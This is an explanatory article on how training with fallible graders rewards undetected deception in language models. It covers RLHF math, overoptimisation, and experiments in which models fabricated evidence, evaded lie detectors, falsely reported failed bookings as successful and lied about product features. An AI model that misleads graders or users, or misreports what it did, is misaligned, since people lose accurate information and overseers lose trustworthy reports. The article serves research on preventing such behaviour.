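# Improving grader accuracy so that training stops rewarding undetected deception

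## How can training reward deception that no one notices?

A large language model is a program that writes text, and developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how human-written text continues. In post-training, it answers questions and attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's judgements, or a program that compares the result with an answer key. Researchers call the model in training the policy because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

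Graders sometimes miss what is wrong with a misleading answer. If that answer scores higher than an honest one, training makes similar answers more common. Developers may not find out, because whatever hid the fault from the grader can also hide it from the people who test the finished model.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known training method of this sort is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled it up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, working with simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to train behaviour, such as a backflip, that people can recognise but struggle to specify in a formula.

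The method starts with comparisons. Raters watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. With a language model, the rater reads two answers to the same question. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people were more consistent at comparing clips than at giving them absolute scores.

People cannot watch everything a policy does over thousands of hours of practice, so the next step is to fit a reward model, a network that learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a number, r, and the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted odds, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings does:

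P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two numbers are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either one. If A's number is higher by 1, the rater picks A about 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Then the policy trains against the reward model, which can score millions of answers without tiring. For language models, developers add a cost for drifting away from the starting point. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the standard objective, which in simplified notation is to maximise

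average r − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. The reason for this KL penalty is that a reward model is only trustworthy on answers resembling those it learned from.

The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, but it doesn't determine the direction. A policy that fully optimised this objective would multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescale. Suppose raters prefer a certain misleading answer to the honest one 70% of the time, a reward gap of about 0.85, and the starting model gives the misleading answer once for every hundred honest ones. With β at 1, the ratio rises to about one in 43. With β at 0.1, the odds grow roughly 4,800-fold, so a 70% preference among raters produces a policy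 that gives the misleading answer about 48 times for every honest one.

### True reward, human approval and proxy reward

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The true reward is what the developer wants, for instance that the answer is correct. Human approval is what raters endorse with the time and knowledge they have. The proxy reward is the reward model's output, and it is the only one of the three that the policy trains on. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes how raters' mistakes affect the policy: raters overlook subtle errors and favor confident or long-winded answers, the reward model learns from those raters, and the policy learns from the reward model.

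Faults can enter at either step, and whether anyone notices them depends on which one. Christiano and colleagues saw a fault in the reward model alone when they fitted it only to comparisons from the beginning of training. On the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies never ended. Raters can see that this is bad play, so new comparisons gathered during training correct such a fault.

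OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object, and the raters approved. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would have repeated the raters' mistake and made the reward model more confident in it.

This behavior can arise without any intent to deceive. The policy began with random movements, some of which happened to line the hand up with the object on the rater's screen. The rater preferred those clips, so the algorithm made such movements more frequent. Actually grasping the object is harder and would have earned little extra reward from a rater who couldn't tell the difference.

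Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random answers add noise, but they don't favour either the real grasp or the fake one. A camera angle that makes the fake look real biases every rater in the same direction, and a reward model cannot distinguish that bias from a genuine preference.

The same thing can happen with text. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a model was asked whether redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read, could improve the publications overall or would bring publishers more money. The model wrongly chose more money. Before RLHF, it defended that choice badly, arguing that publishers who stop charging readers can spend the subscription income they would have had. After RLHF, it defended the same choice with what looked like quotations from economic studies,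 claiming gains that included $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American one. Wen and colleagues class this as fabricated evidence. Even if the figures were correct, gains to national economies would not show that publishers earn more.

This answer earns no true reward because the answer key, which several people had settled without a time limit, has the other option. The human rater nevertheless approved it, commenting, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The rater had three minutes, and passages in this dataset average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments).

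The proxy reward had taken shape before that rater arrived, from earlier human judgements. If the people behind those judgements also tended to side with arguments that carried quotations and numbers, then a high score is an accurate prediction of what a rater will choose. The reward model can do its job perfectly and still pay for the wrong answer. Training then raises the probability of the borrowed authority along with the wrong choice, and the next rater meets more of both. (How often this happens, as against whether it can, is a matter for experiments with human raters.)

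### What counts as deception

The word "deceptive" ordinarily implies intention, so it fits the robot hand poorly. Many AI researchers use a functional definition instead. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, calls a signal deceptive when it leads a receiver to a false belief, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the sender. In RLHF, the signal is the answer, the receiver is the grader, the action is approval, and the benefit is reward. The survey's formal version also requires the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's, even though the definition is meant to avoid relying on mental states. A small network that controls a robot hand may have no belief about whether it holds the object. The looser definition, without this requirement, is more useful for examining what training rewards. Under it, an answer is deceptive if it systematically misleads the grader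 and the policy produces it because misleading the grader increases reward.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that contradicts one's own belief, with the intent that someone accept it. Being wrong means having a false belief. To separate the two in a language model, they ask about a fact neutrally, several times, and treat a consistent reply as the model's belief. Then they put the model in a situation where a falsehood would be convenient, such as drafting a press statement, and check whether it contradicts that belief. They do not test for intent separately; it is built into the scenarios. The leading models of early 2025 whose rates they list lied in 27% to 63% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Teaching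 a model more facts therefore reduces its errors without making it more honest.

A typical reward model scores an answer without access to the policy's beliefs, so a convincing falsehood gets the same reward whether or not the policy represents it as false. This distinction between lies and honest mistakes matters more for choosing a remedy. A lie detector that looks for signs of what the policy represents as true can help only if the policy represents the truth somewhere, whereas a grader with access to the correct answer can penalize both lies and honest mistakes.

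Deception can also begin as an accident. A model that lacks a reference may invent one, and a reader may happen to be impressed. *AI Deception* (2025) calls this an incidentally beneficial error and reserves "deception" for falsehoods that recur reliably and become more likely the more they benefit the model. RLHF with a fallible grader turns such errors into deception. When the grader approves an invented reference, training reinforces the behavior, and after enough rounds the model invents references because earlier inventions scored well.

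It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour how far training has pushed it towards deception. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, even though it contains no deceptive mechanism. He proposes comparing falsehoods that benefit the model, such as denying a trade that happened to protect the winnings, with falsehoods that gain it nothing, such as confessing to a trade that never happened. If a model leans towards only the beneficial kind, the benefit of misleading is probably part of the cause. Even then, he argues, the strategy may have come from elsewhere, as when someone reads out a misleading script that another person wrote.

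Much of what language models say that is false comes from imitating human text rather than from reward. Human text contains misconceptions, for instance that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, and a model that predicts the text will repeat them. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) counts this as deception because it systematically causes false beliefs in the service of a goal other than truth. Shkolnikov objects that a model which repeats a common error does not favour it for its misleading effect. Whichever definition is right, imitated and rewarded deception have different causes and leave different traces. Imitated deception is roughly as common as the training text makes it, and it takes forms that people already use. Rewarded deception can start out rare and grows as optimisation continues. Its form depends on what the grader fails to check, so changing the grader should change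 it.

Training can only reinforce answers that the model at least occasionally gives. Many of a language model's first attempts to bluff and flatter come from human writing, and training can then reinforce them.

### Fixing the grader or cleaning the data

If misleading answers spread because they score better, they should stop spreading when they no longer do. So the proposal is to make the grader accurate enough that a misleading answer earns, on average, no more than the honest answer the policy could have given instead. The grader doesn't need to catch every deception. How many it must catch depends on how much reward the policy loses by being honest and how large the penalty is for a caught deception. OpenAI's fix for the robot hand was a small case of this. The researchers drew thick white lines into the scene so that raters could judge depth, and the trick no longer earned reward.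 Wen and colleagues found some evidence for text as well. When they trained a model on the true reward instead of the proxy, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

The obvious alternative is to remove deceptive examples from the training data, so that the model has nothing to copy. Training data does affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different selections of text, then asked them to choose between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action for an AI assistant. Filtering out most discussion of AI cut the misbehaving choices from 45% to 31%. Keeping the discussion and adding invented stories of AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the text, cut them to 9%, and much of that advantage remained after later training. But the filter removed writing about AI rather than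 deceptive writing in general, and the test did not put the models under pressure to please a grader who could be fooled.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) examines synthetic training data for agents, meaning task records generated by another model. Even after developers screen these records for harmful actions, the new model can pick up a disposition from the model that generated them, and that disposition can surface later in a different setting.

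The larger problem is that even a perfect filter would not change the incentive. The robot hand had no deceptive examples and found its trick by trial and error, starting from random movements. For a language model, clean data would make misleading answers rarer at the start of training. Under a KL penalty that reduction carries through to the end, though it may not be enough. Suppose that in the earlier illustration, with β at 0.1 and raters who prefer the misleading answer 70% of the time, filtering makes that answer ten times rarer initially, at one for every thousand honest ones. The fully optimised policy still gives the misleading answer almost five times as often as the honest one. If better-informed raters were evenly split between the two answers, the reward gap would be zero, and there would still be only one misleading answer for every thousand honest ones.

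## How accurate must a grader be before honesty pays?

The threshold is easy to compute once each outcome has a number. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a convenient set. An honest answer earns 1, a lie that gets past the grader earns 2, and a lie that the grader catches earns −1. Suppose the grader catches a share d of all lies, its detection rate. A lie then earns on average

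2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

which is less than 1 whenever d is above 1/3. So a grader that misses most lies can still make honesty the better bet. At a detection rate of 40%, lying earns 0.8 on average and honesty earns 1.

Graders also flag honest answers by mistake. If this happens to a share f of them (the false alarm rate), and a flagged honest answer also earns −1, then honesty earns only 1 − 2f on average, and the condition becomes

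d > (1 + 2f) / 3

A false alarm rate of 10% raises the required detection rate to 40%, and one of 25% raises it to 50%. A grader can't satisfy the condition by flagging everything, because its false alarm rate would then be 100%, which raises the required detection rate to 100%.

For any other rewards, let h be the reward for an honest answer, u the reward for an undetected lie and c the reward for a flagged answer. Honesty earns more reward on average than lying when d > (u − h + f(h − c)) / (u − c). If an undetected lie earns the same as an honest answer, as it does with graders that only mark answers right or wrong, this simplifies to d > f, so the grader need only flag lies more often than it flags honest answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such graders, reports a matching rule for random errors: the policy improves when d − f is positive,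 drifts when it is zero and deteriorates when it is negative.

Under the general formula, a developer could in principle check few answers and punish caught lies heavily. With a reward of −10 for a caught lie, the break-even rate without false alarms drops to 1/12. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach using audits during training. Stronger reward models checked a random share of the answers, and an answer was penalized if its score exceeded its checked quality by too much. The audit rate times the penalty was held constant, so the average deterrent was the same. Without audits, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time. This rose to 67.2% when 2% of answers were audited with a penalty of 50 times the excess, and to 71.4% when 20% were audited with a penalty of 5 times the excess. Wang and colleagues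 attribute part of the difference to noise, because a few unlucky answers dominate each update when penalties are rare and very large.

### Why average accuracy misleads

The inequality uses a single d for every lie, which assumes that all lies are equally likely to be caught. In practice, graders miss some kinds of wrong answer far more often than others, and a policy can learn which kinds they miss.

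Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random from systematic grader error. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, while the chance of a systematic error depends on what the answer looks like, such as whether it contains a certain word. They trained two small models on sums with long decimals, where a program can check every answer, and deliberately added errors to the checker. Random wrong approvals or rejections, at rates of 20% or 50%, mostly just slowed learning. Approving any answer that contained a chosen keyword did much more harm. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with an intact checker, 64.3% when the keyword was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

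The keywords had such different effects because they affected the rest of the answer differently. A model could open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum. But to include "python", the model began writing program code that nobody ran, followed by supposed output with a made-up number. Rewarding the keyword therefore also rewarded a fabricated calculation, and the model lost the ability to do real ones.

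The checker's initial error rate did not predict these results. In another run, the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one. Egashira and colleagues then had it accept errors in only one direction. This halved the range of errors it let through, but the results got worse because the policy learned to aim consistently high or low. Predictable wrongful rejections were less harmful, because a policy can work around them and still give the right answer, whereas a wrongful approval removes its reason to find the right answer. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and went on learning arithmetic.

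Random errors can also make training fail. Gupta and Joshi cite one model that scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Another model they cite collapsed with 30% reversed, where the rule predicts only slower learning. If errors are random, training can partly correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, do this using the two average error rates, but those rates don't identify which lies the grader missed.

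A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a policy's answers start out 90% honest, 9% lies that the grader always catches, and 1% lies that it never catches. The payoffs are 1, −1 and 2 as before. The grader catches 90% of the lies, far above the break-even rate, and lying earns −0.7 on average.

Full optimisation under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight of exp(s × r), where s = 1/β is the strength of optimisation. The last column of the table shows a grader that also catches 90% of lies, but at random, so every kind of lie earns −0.7 on average.

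| Strength s | Deceptive answers, fixed blind spot | Share of those the grader catches | Deceptive answers, random misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 4% | 31% | 2% |
| 3 | 18% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 62% | under 0.001% | 0.002% |

With the fixed blind spot, total deception first falls from 10% to 4%, but only because detectable lies become rarer. Undetectable lies have by then tripled, from 1% of answers to 3%, so a developer who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the grader works. Total deception returns to 10% when s reaches about 2.3. A grader that caught only half of all lies, but at random, would leave less than 1% deception at s = 5.

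Harsher penalties would not reduce the 62%, since the grader catches hardly any of the remaining lies. The grader has to miss fewer lies in the first place. To hold deception to 1% at s = 5, undetectable lies could make up no more than about 6 in every 100,000 of the starting policy's answers. If 10% of those answers are lies, as before, the grader would have to detect more than 99.9% of the lies, whereas the break-even formula gave 33%.

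Real graders can behave like the one in the third column. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers one grader rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them grew stronger. Cundy and Gleave trained models against a lie detector with the same payoffs. Models that learned by trying out their own answers became mostly deceptive once the detection rate fell below roughly 70–75%, about twice the break-even rate. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers deceived less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

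### When a behaviour grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result behind the table. Let g be any measurable feature of an answer, for instance 1 if it is deceptive and 0 if it isn't. Full optimisation under a KL penalty changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(s × r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance under the starting policy and Z is the average of exp(s × r), also under the starting policy. (The paper writes β for what is s here.) Since Z is always positive, a behaviour grows exactly when it covaries, among the starting policy's own answers, with the exponentiated reward.

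A behaviour that an answer either has or lacks becomes more common if the answers with it have a higher average weight than the answers without it. If a share p of the starting answers are deceptive, that share changes by p(1 − p)(D − H)/Z, where D and H are the average weights of deceptive and honest answers. In the illustration, at s = 1, D is 1.1 and H is 2.7, so deception becomes less common. At s = 3, D is 40 and H is 20, so it becomes more common. Almost all of that 40 comes from the one lie in ten that the grader never catches.

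When optimisation is weak, exp(s × r) is close to 1 + s × r, so only average reward matters. Deception then grows if deceptive answers earn more on average than honest ones. This is the break-even inequality, which is correct only when optimisation is weak.

As s increases, the exponential gives more weight to the highest rewards, until the outcome depends on the highest-scoring lie rather than the average one. Best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, has the same effect without any training. In the illustration, an undetectable lie outscores every other answer whenever it is drawn. Picking the best of two answers cuts deception to about 3%, but the figure rises back to near 10% with ten answers and to 63% with a hundred. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which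 a reward that correlates with quality among the starting answers still favours the worst of three answers, which the model gives only 2% of the time.

Two experiments test the covariance idea. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average, a bias they trace to human raters. Best-of-n sampling then made a model agree more often on those questions and less often on the others, as the covariance idea predicts.

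Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, changed how much a reward model rewarded headings, lists and other features. They used the covariance of each feature with the change in reward to predict how a policy would respond. The predictions got the direction right in all 20 cases where they agreed across six starting policies, and accounted for 82% of the size of the response after 200 training steps.

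The researchers also forecast how much reward the policy would gain without improving in quality. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the alterations almost perfectly. By step 200 the ranking had reversed, although the forecast held up when the researchers swapped in better reward models instead of altering features. Their further analysis links the reversal to how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A covariance measured on the starting policy's answers describes the incentives at that point, and the incentives change as the answers do. The policies had also moved only about a quarter as far as full optimisation implies, so real training goes only part of the way to the limit that the table's percentages describe.

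### Overoptimisation

Researchers had measured the same problem, for overall answer quality, years before the theorem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model as the true reward because it was cheaper than human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then trained policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is called overoptimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

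The curves were regular enough to fit with formulas. If D is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model, the gold score changed by

D(a − bD) for best-of-n sampling
D(a − b log D) for reinforcement learning

The first curve peaks at D = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted it on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000. Larger reward models and more data to train them on delayed and reduced the decline. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

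They also showed that the simplest kind of random error can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so selecting for a high proxy score never lowers the true reward. Since the gold score did fall, either the noise had more extreme values than a bell curve would produce or the errors depended on the answers themselves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays correct.

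Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and the formula for reinforcement learning fits there too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

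In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues found that true quality levelled off instead of declining, probably because of the KL penalty, but 41% to 66% of the total gain in proxy reward did not reflect real improvement. What the policies learned depended on the reward model. Neither of the two reward models could check facts, but one rewarded confident detail and the other rewarded the appearance of diligence. When asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, policies trained on the first invented details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained on the second did so only 17% and 30% of the time. They had learned to avoid answering, and left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

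How hard can a developer safely optimise, then? According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, that depends on how much data trained the grader. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The formula fitted experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters closely. It is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a grader with more of the same data, because ten times as many comparisons raise the safe value of K by only about 2.3.

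### What the calculation assumes

The payoffs were the same for every question, but in practice they will vary. If a model doesn't know the answer, admitting that may earn 0 instead of 1, which would double the break-even detection rate to 2/3. Bluffing is therefore harder to deter than lying about something the model knows.

The grader was also fixed, whereas developers can update theirs during training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing so every tenth step was enough to rescue most of the runs that had stalled, but the run heading for collapse needed it every second step. Even then, the policy kept the trigger in most cases and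 learned to produce it alongside correct reasoning.

Finally, the calculation covers only lies that the starting policy already produces sometimes, and in a real run a very rare lie may never be graded. In the keyword experiments, rare phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers usually disappeared before the policy could exploit them. This protection may not last, because each update changes which answers the policy produces next. A lie absent from the first thousand samples may appear later, and the detection rate measured on those samples does not cover it.

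## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead their raters?

Arithmetic can show when a misleading answer would earn a higher reward, but it takes an experiment to show whether a model learns to fool real people. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Other researchers have since found serious faults in its training code, so how much it proves is now disputed.

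This question involves three separate claims. The first is that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead raters. The second is that models in experiments have acted on this incentive. The third is that the effect is large in companies' ordinary training. Someone can accept the first claim without accepting that the incentive has much effect on the models people use.

### The experiment with human raters

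Wen and colleagues needed tasks with known answers. For reading, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, and reduced the options for each question to the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

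Two models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, were trained first to imitate human answers and then with reinforcement learning. For reading, the reward came from one of two alternative models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the general one on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the model was rewarded when its program passed the problem's two simplest tests. This was similar to how raters checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between raters and 0.49 for the full set of tests.

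Next, people judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task. For the reading task, the raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and the researchers had already dropped candidates who blindly agreed with whatever they read.

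The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three settings, but the raters' verdicts did:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

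The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the raters misjudged more than half of its reading answers. About half of those answers were right, so an error rate above 50% fails the break-even condition for right-or-wrong graders (d > f). Before training, the raters flagged wrong answers more often than right ones by about 14 percentage points. Afterwards they flagged right answers more often, by about 17 points. With the general reward model, the margin in favour of right answers shrank from about 18 points to 4. If a developer had measured these raters on the starting model's answers, found them adequate and used them for a further round of training, that round would have rewarded wrong answers more than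 right ones in the first case and favoured right answers only slightly in the second.

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the setting, so the result was not due to a few gullible raters. The raters also kept up their effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's (558 seconds versus 540) and writing slightly more tests for them.

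The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but it was bad at it before training. The invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or supported the other option, and the argument could switch from one answer to the other. After training, the model argued consistently for one answer and selected passages that seemed to support it, and its errors were hidden in plausible causal reasoning.

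In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all the tests that a rater wrote, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. On one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite and the trained model's only 26.8%, yet raters caught the starting model's error and approved the trained model's program. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, with fewer separate functions. Raters who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own simple tests, the kind the model had trained to pass.

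The control models, which were rewarded for true correctness, did become more accurate, and they misled people far less. When people judged their answers to 160 of the same questions, the reading raters often said they were unsure because they found the arguments unconvincing. Training had rewarded these models for choosing the right option but not for explaining it.

They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had caught flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead through reinforcement learning.

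### Faults in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, planned to extend the original experiment from human to AI feedback. When they ran the original code on the reading task, each trained model chose one letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model chose "B" in 88.5% of cases.

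The code cut every story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, although Llama 2 can process about 4,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that in 86–88% of cases the cut version lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story.

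In this position, a policy can rarely work out the right answer and a reward model can't determine whether it did, so training can only improve how convincing the argument sounds. Better grading can prevent deception only if the policy has an honest answer that can compete with the misleading one, and here it mostly had none.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story, which required a newer model that can read longer texts, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The reward again rose during training, but accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%. In the original run, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

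The rerun doesn't show that the whole effect was a bug. It covered only one of the three settings, and no people judged the new answers. It also changed several things at once. For instance, the new instructions told the reward model to distrust any quotation not marked as matching the story word for word. That change alone could have removed much of the reward for invented evidence.

The most informative run kept the new model and instructions but left out the context again, as in the original experiment. Accuracy dropped to near chance, so the missing context explains why the policy failed to learn the right answers. But accuracy did not decline during training, whereas in the original experiment it did. Something besides the missing context must have contributed to that decline, perhaps the older model or the order in which it reasoned and answered. Chandna and colleagues attribute the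 original reward hacking entirely to the missing context, which this run does not justify. They seem right to reply that the result is fragile either way, since the decline may not generalise if a new model or a modest change of instructions can remove it.

They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls while the reward rises. But the central finding of the original experiment was that raters approved more of the wrong answers while accuracy stayed about the same. A policy whose accuracy stayed near chance could still have become better at defending its mistakes, and only new human ratings could show whether it did.

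The programming task had milder faults. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off before the end, and programs could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain on this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect there.

### How much of the result survives

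Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They described the work as a model organism, meaning a simplified system built to study a problem. They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception, or written a reward for deceiving people. A reward model that is not given the passage stands in for a rater who lacks the time to check a long one. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts.

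The point about hurried raters has some merit, since someone with three minutes and a passage of several thousand words has to judge largely by the argument. But even a hurried rater can look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The reply's case for keeping the story from the policy is weaker, because a company that builds an assistant to answer questions about documents normally lets it read them. The paper had also presented its pipeline as standard without mentioning the cuts, so readers reasonably took its numbers as estimates for normal training.

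The raters did approve more wrong answers after training, and the re-examination does not dispute this. This shows that a policy can learn from an automatic reward how to fool people who had no part in its training. That result was not guaranteed, because many tricks that raise an automatic score look absurd to a person. In one earlier case that Wen and colleagues cite, a model trained to score well on a word-overlap measure wrote barely readable summaries.

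The size of the effect is not a reliable estimate for ordinary RLHF, at least on the reading task. The programming figures are more reliable, though the reward there came from two tests rather than from a model of human approval. If the control run used the same shortened stories, it is still evidence that a more accurate reward reduced false approvals, even when the policy rarely had the information needed to answer.

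### Models that had the facts

The reading task doesn't establish whether a model will mislead when it could have been honest. Experiments on shopping and booking assistants bear directly on this question, because the assistant had the relevant facts and the user did not. However, other language models played the users in training.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, a version of Llama 3 that had started out almost entirely well-behaved learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead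 acted as if it hadn't yet tried to book and asked the user for more details.

Williams and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, review the training conversations and discard harmful ones. This stopped the false reports, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, asking, for example, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A user who no longer wants a ticket won't ask what happened to the booking. The filtering removed one way of hiding the failure but not the incentive to hide it, so the assistant learned another way that was harder to recognise.

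In another scenario, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as returning to drug use, but only some rewarded the assistant for giving it. Even when those who did made up just 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from the description of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Their feedback was wrong every time, but feedback from the other 98% was sound, so an average across all users cannot reveal this blind spot.

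The harmful behaviour did not show up on standard public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, where the assistant trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the model before training. Adding safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the behaviour but improved the test scores, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the remedy was working.

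The shopping experiments in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measure how far a model's claims differ from the information it has. The assistant could see a table of product features, while the customer could see at most the price. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer and rated each conversation before learning whether the product was good. This rater could not catch false claims about features, so its detection rate was close to zero by design.

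In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the resulting assistants in 3,600 scenarios. In each, a customer wanted a certain feature, and the researchers controlled whether a table listed it as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent, or had no entry for it. When the table listed the feature as absent, the assistant claimed it was present in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. When the table had no entry, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

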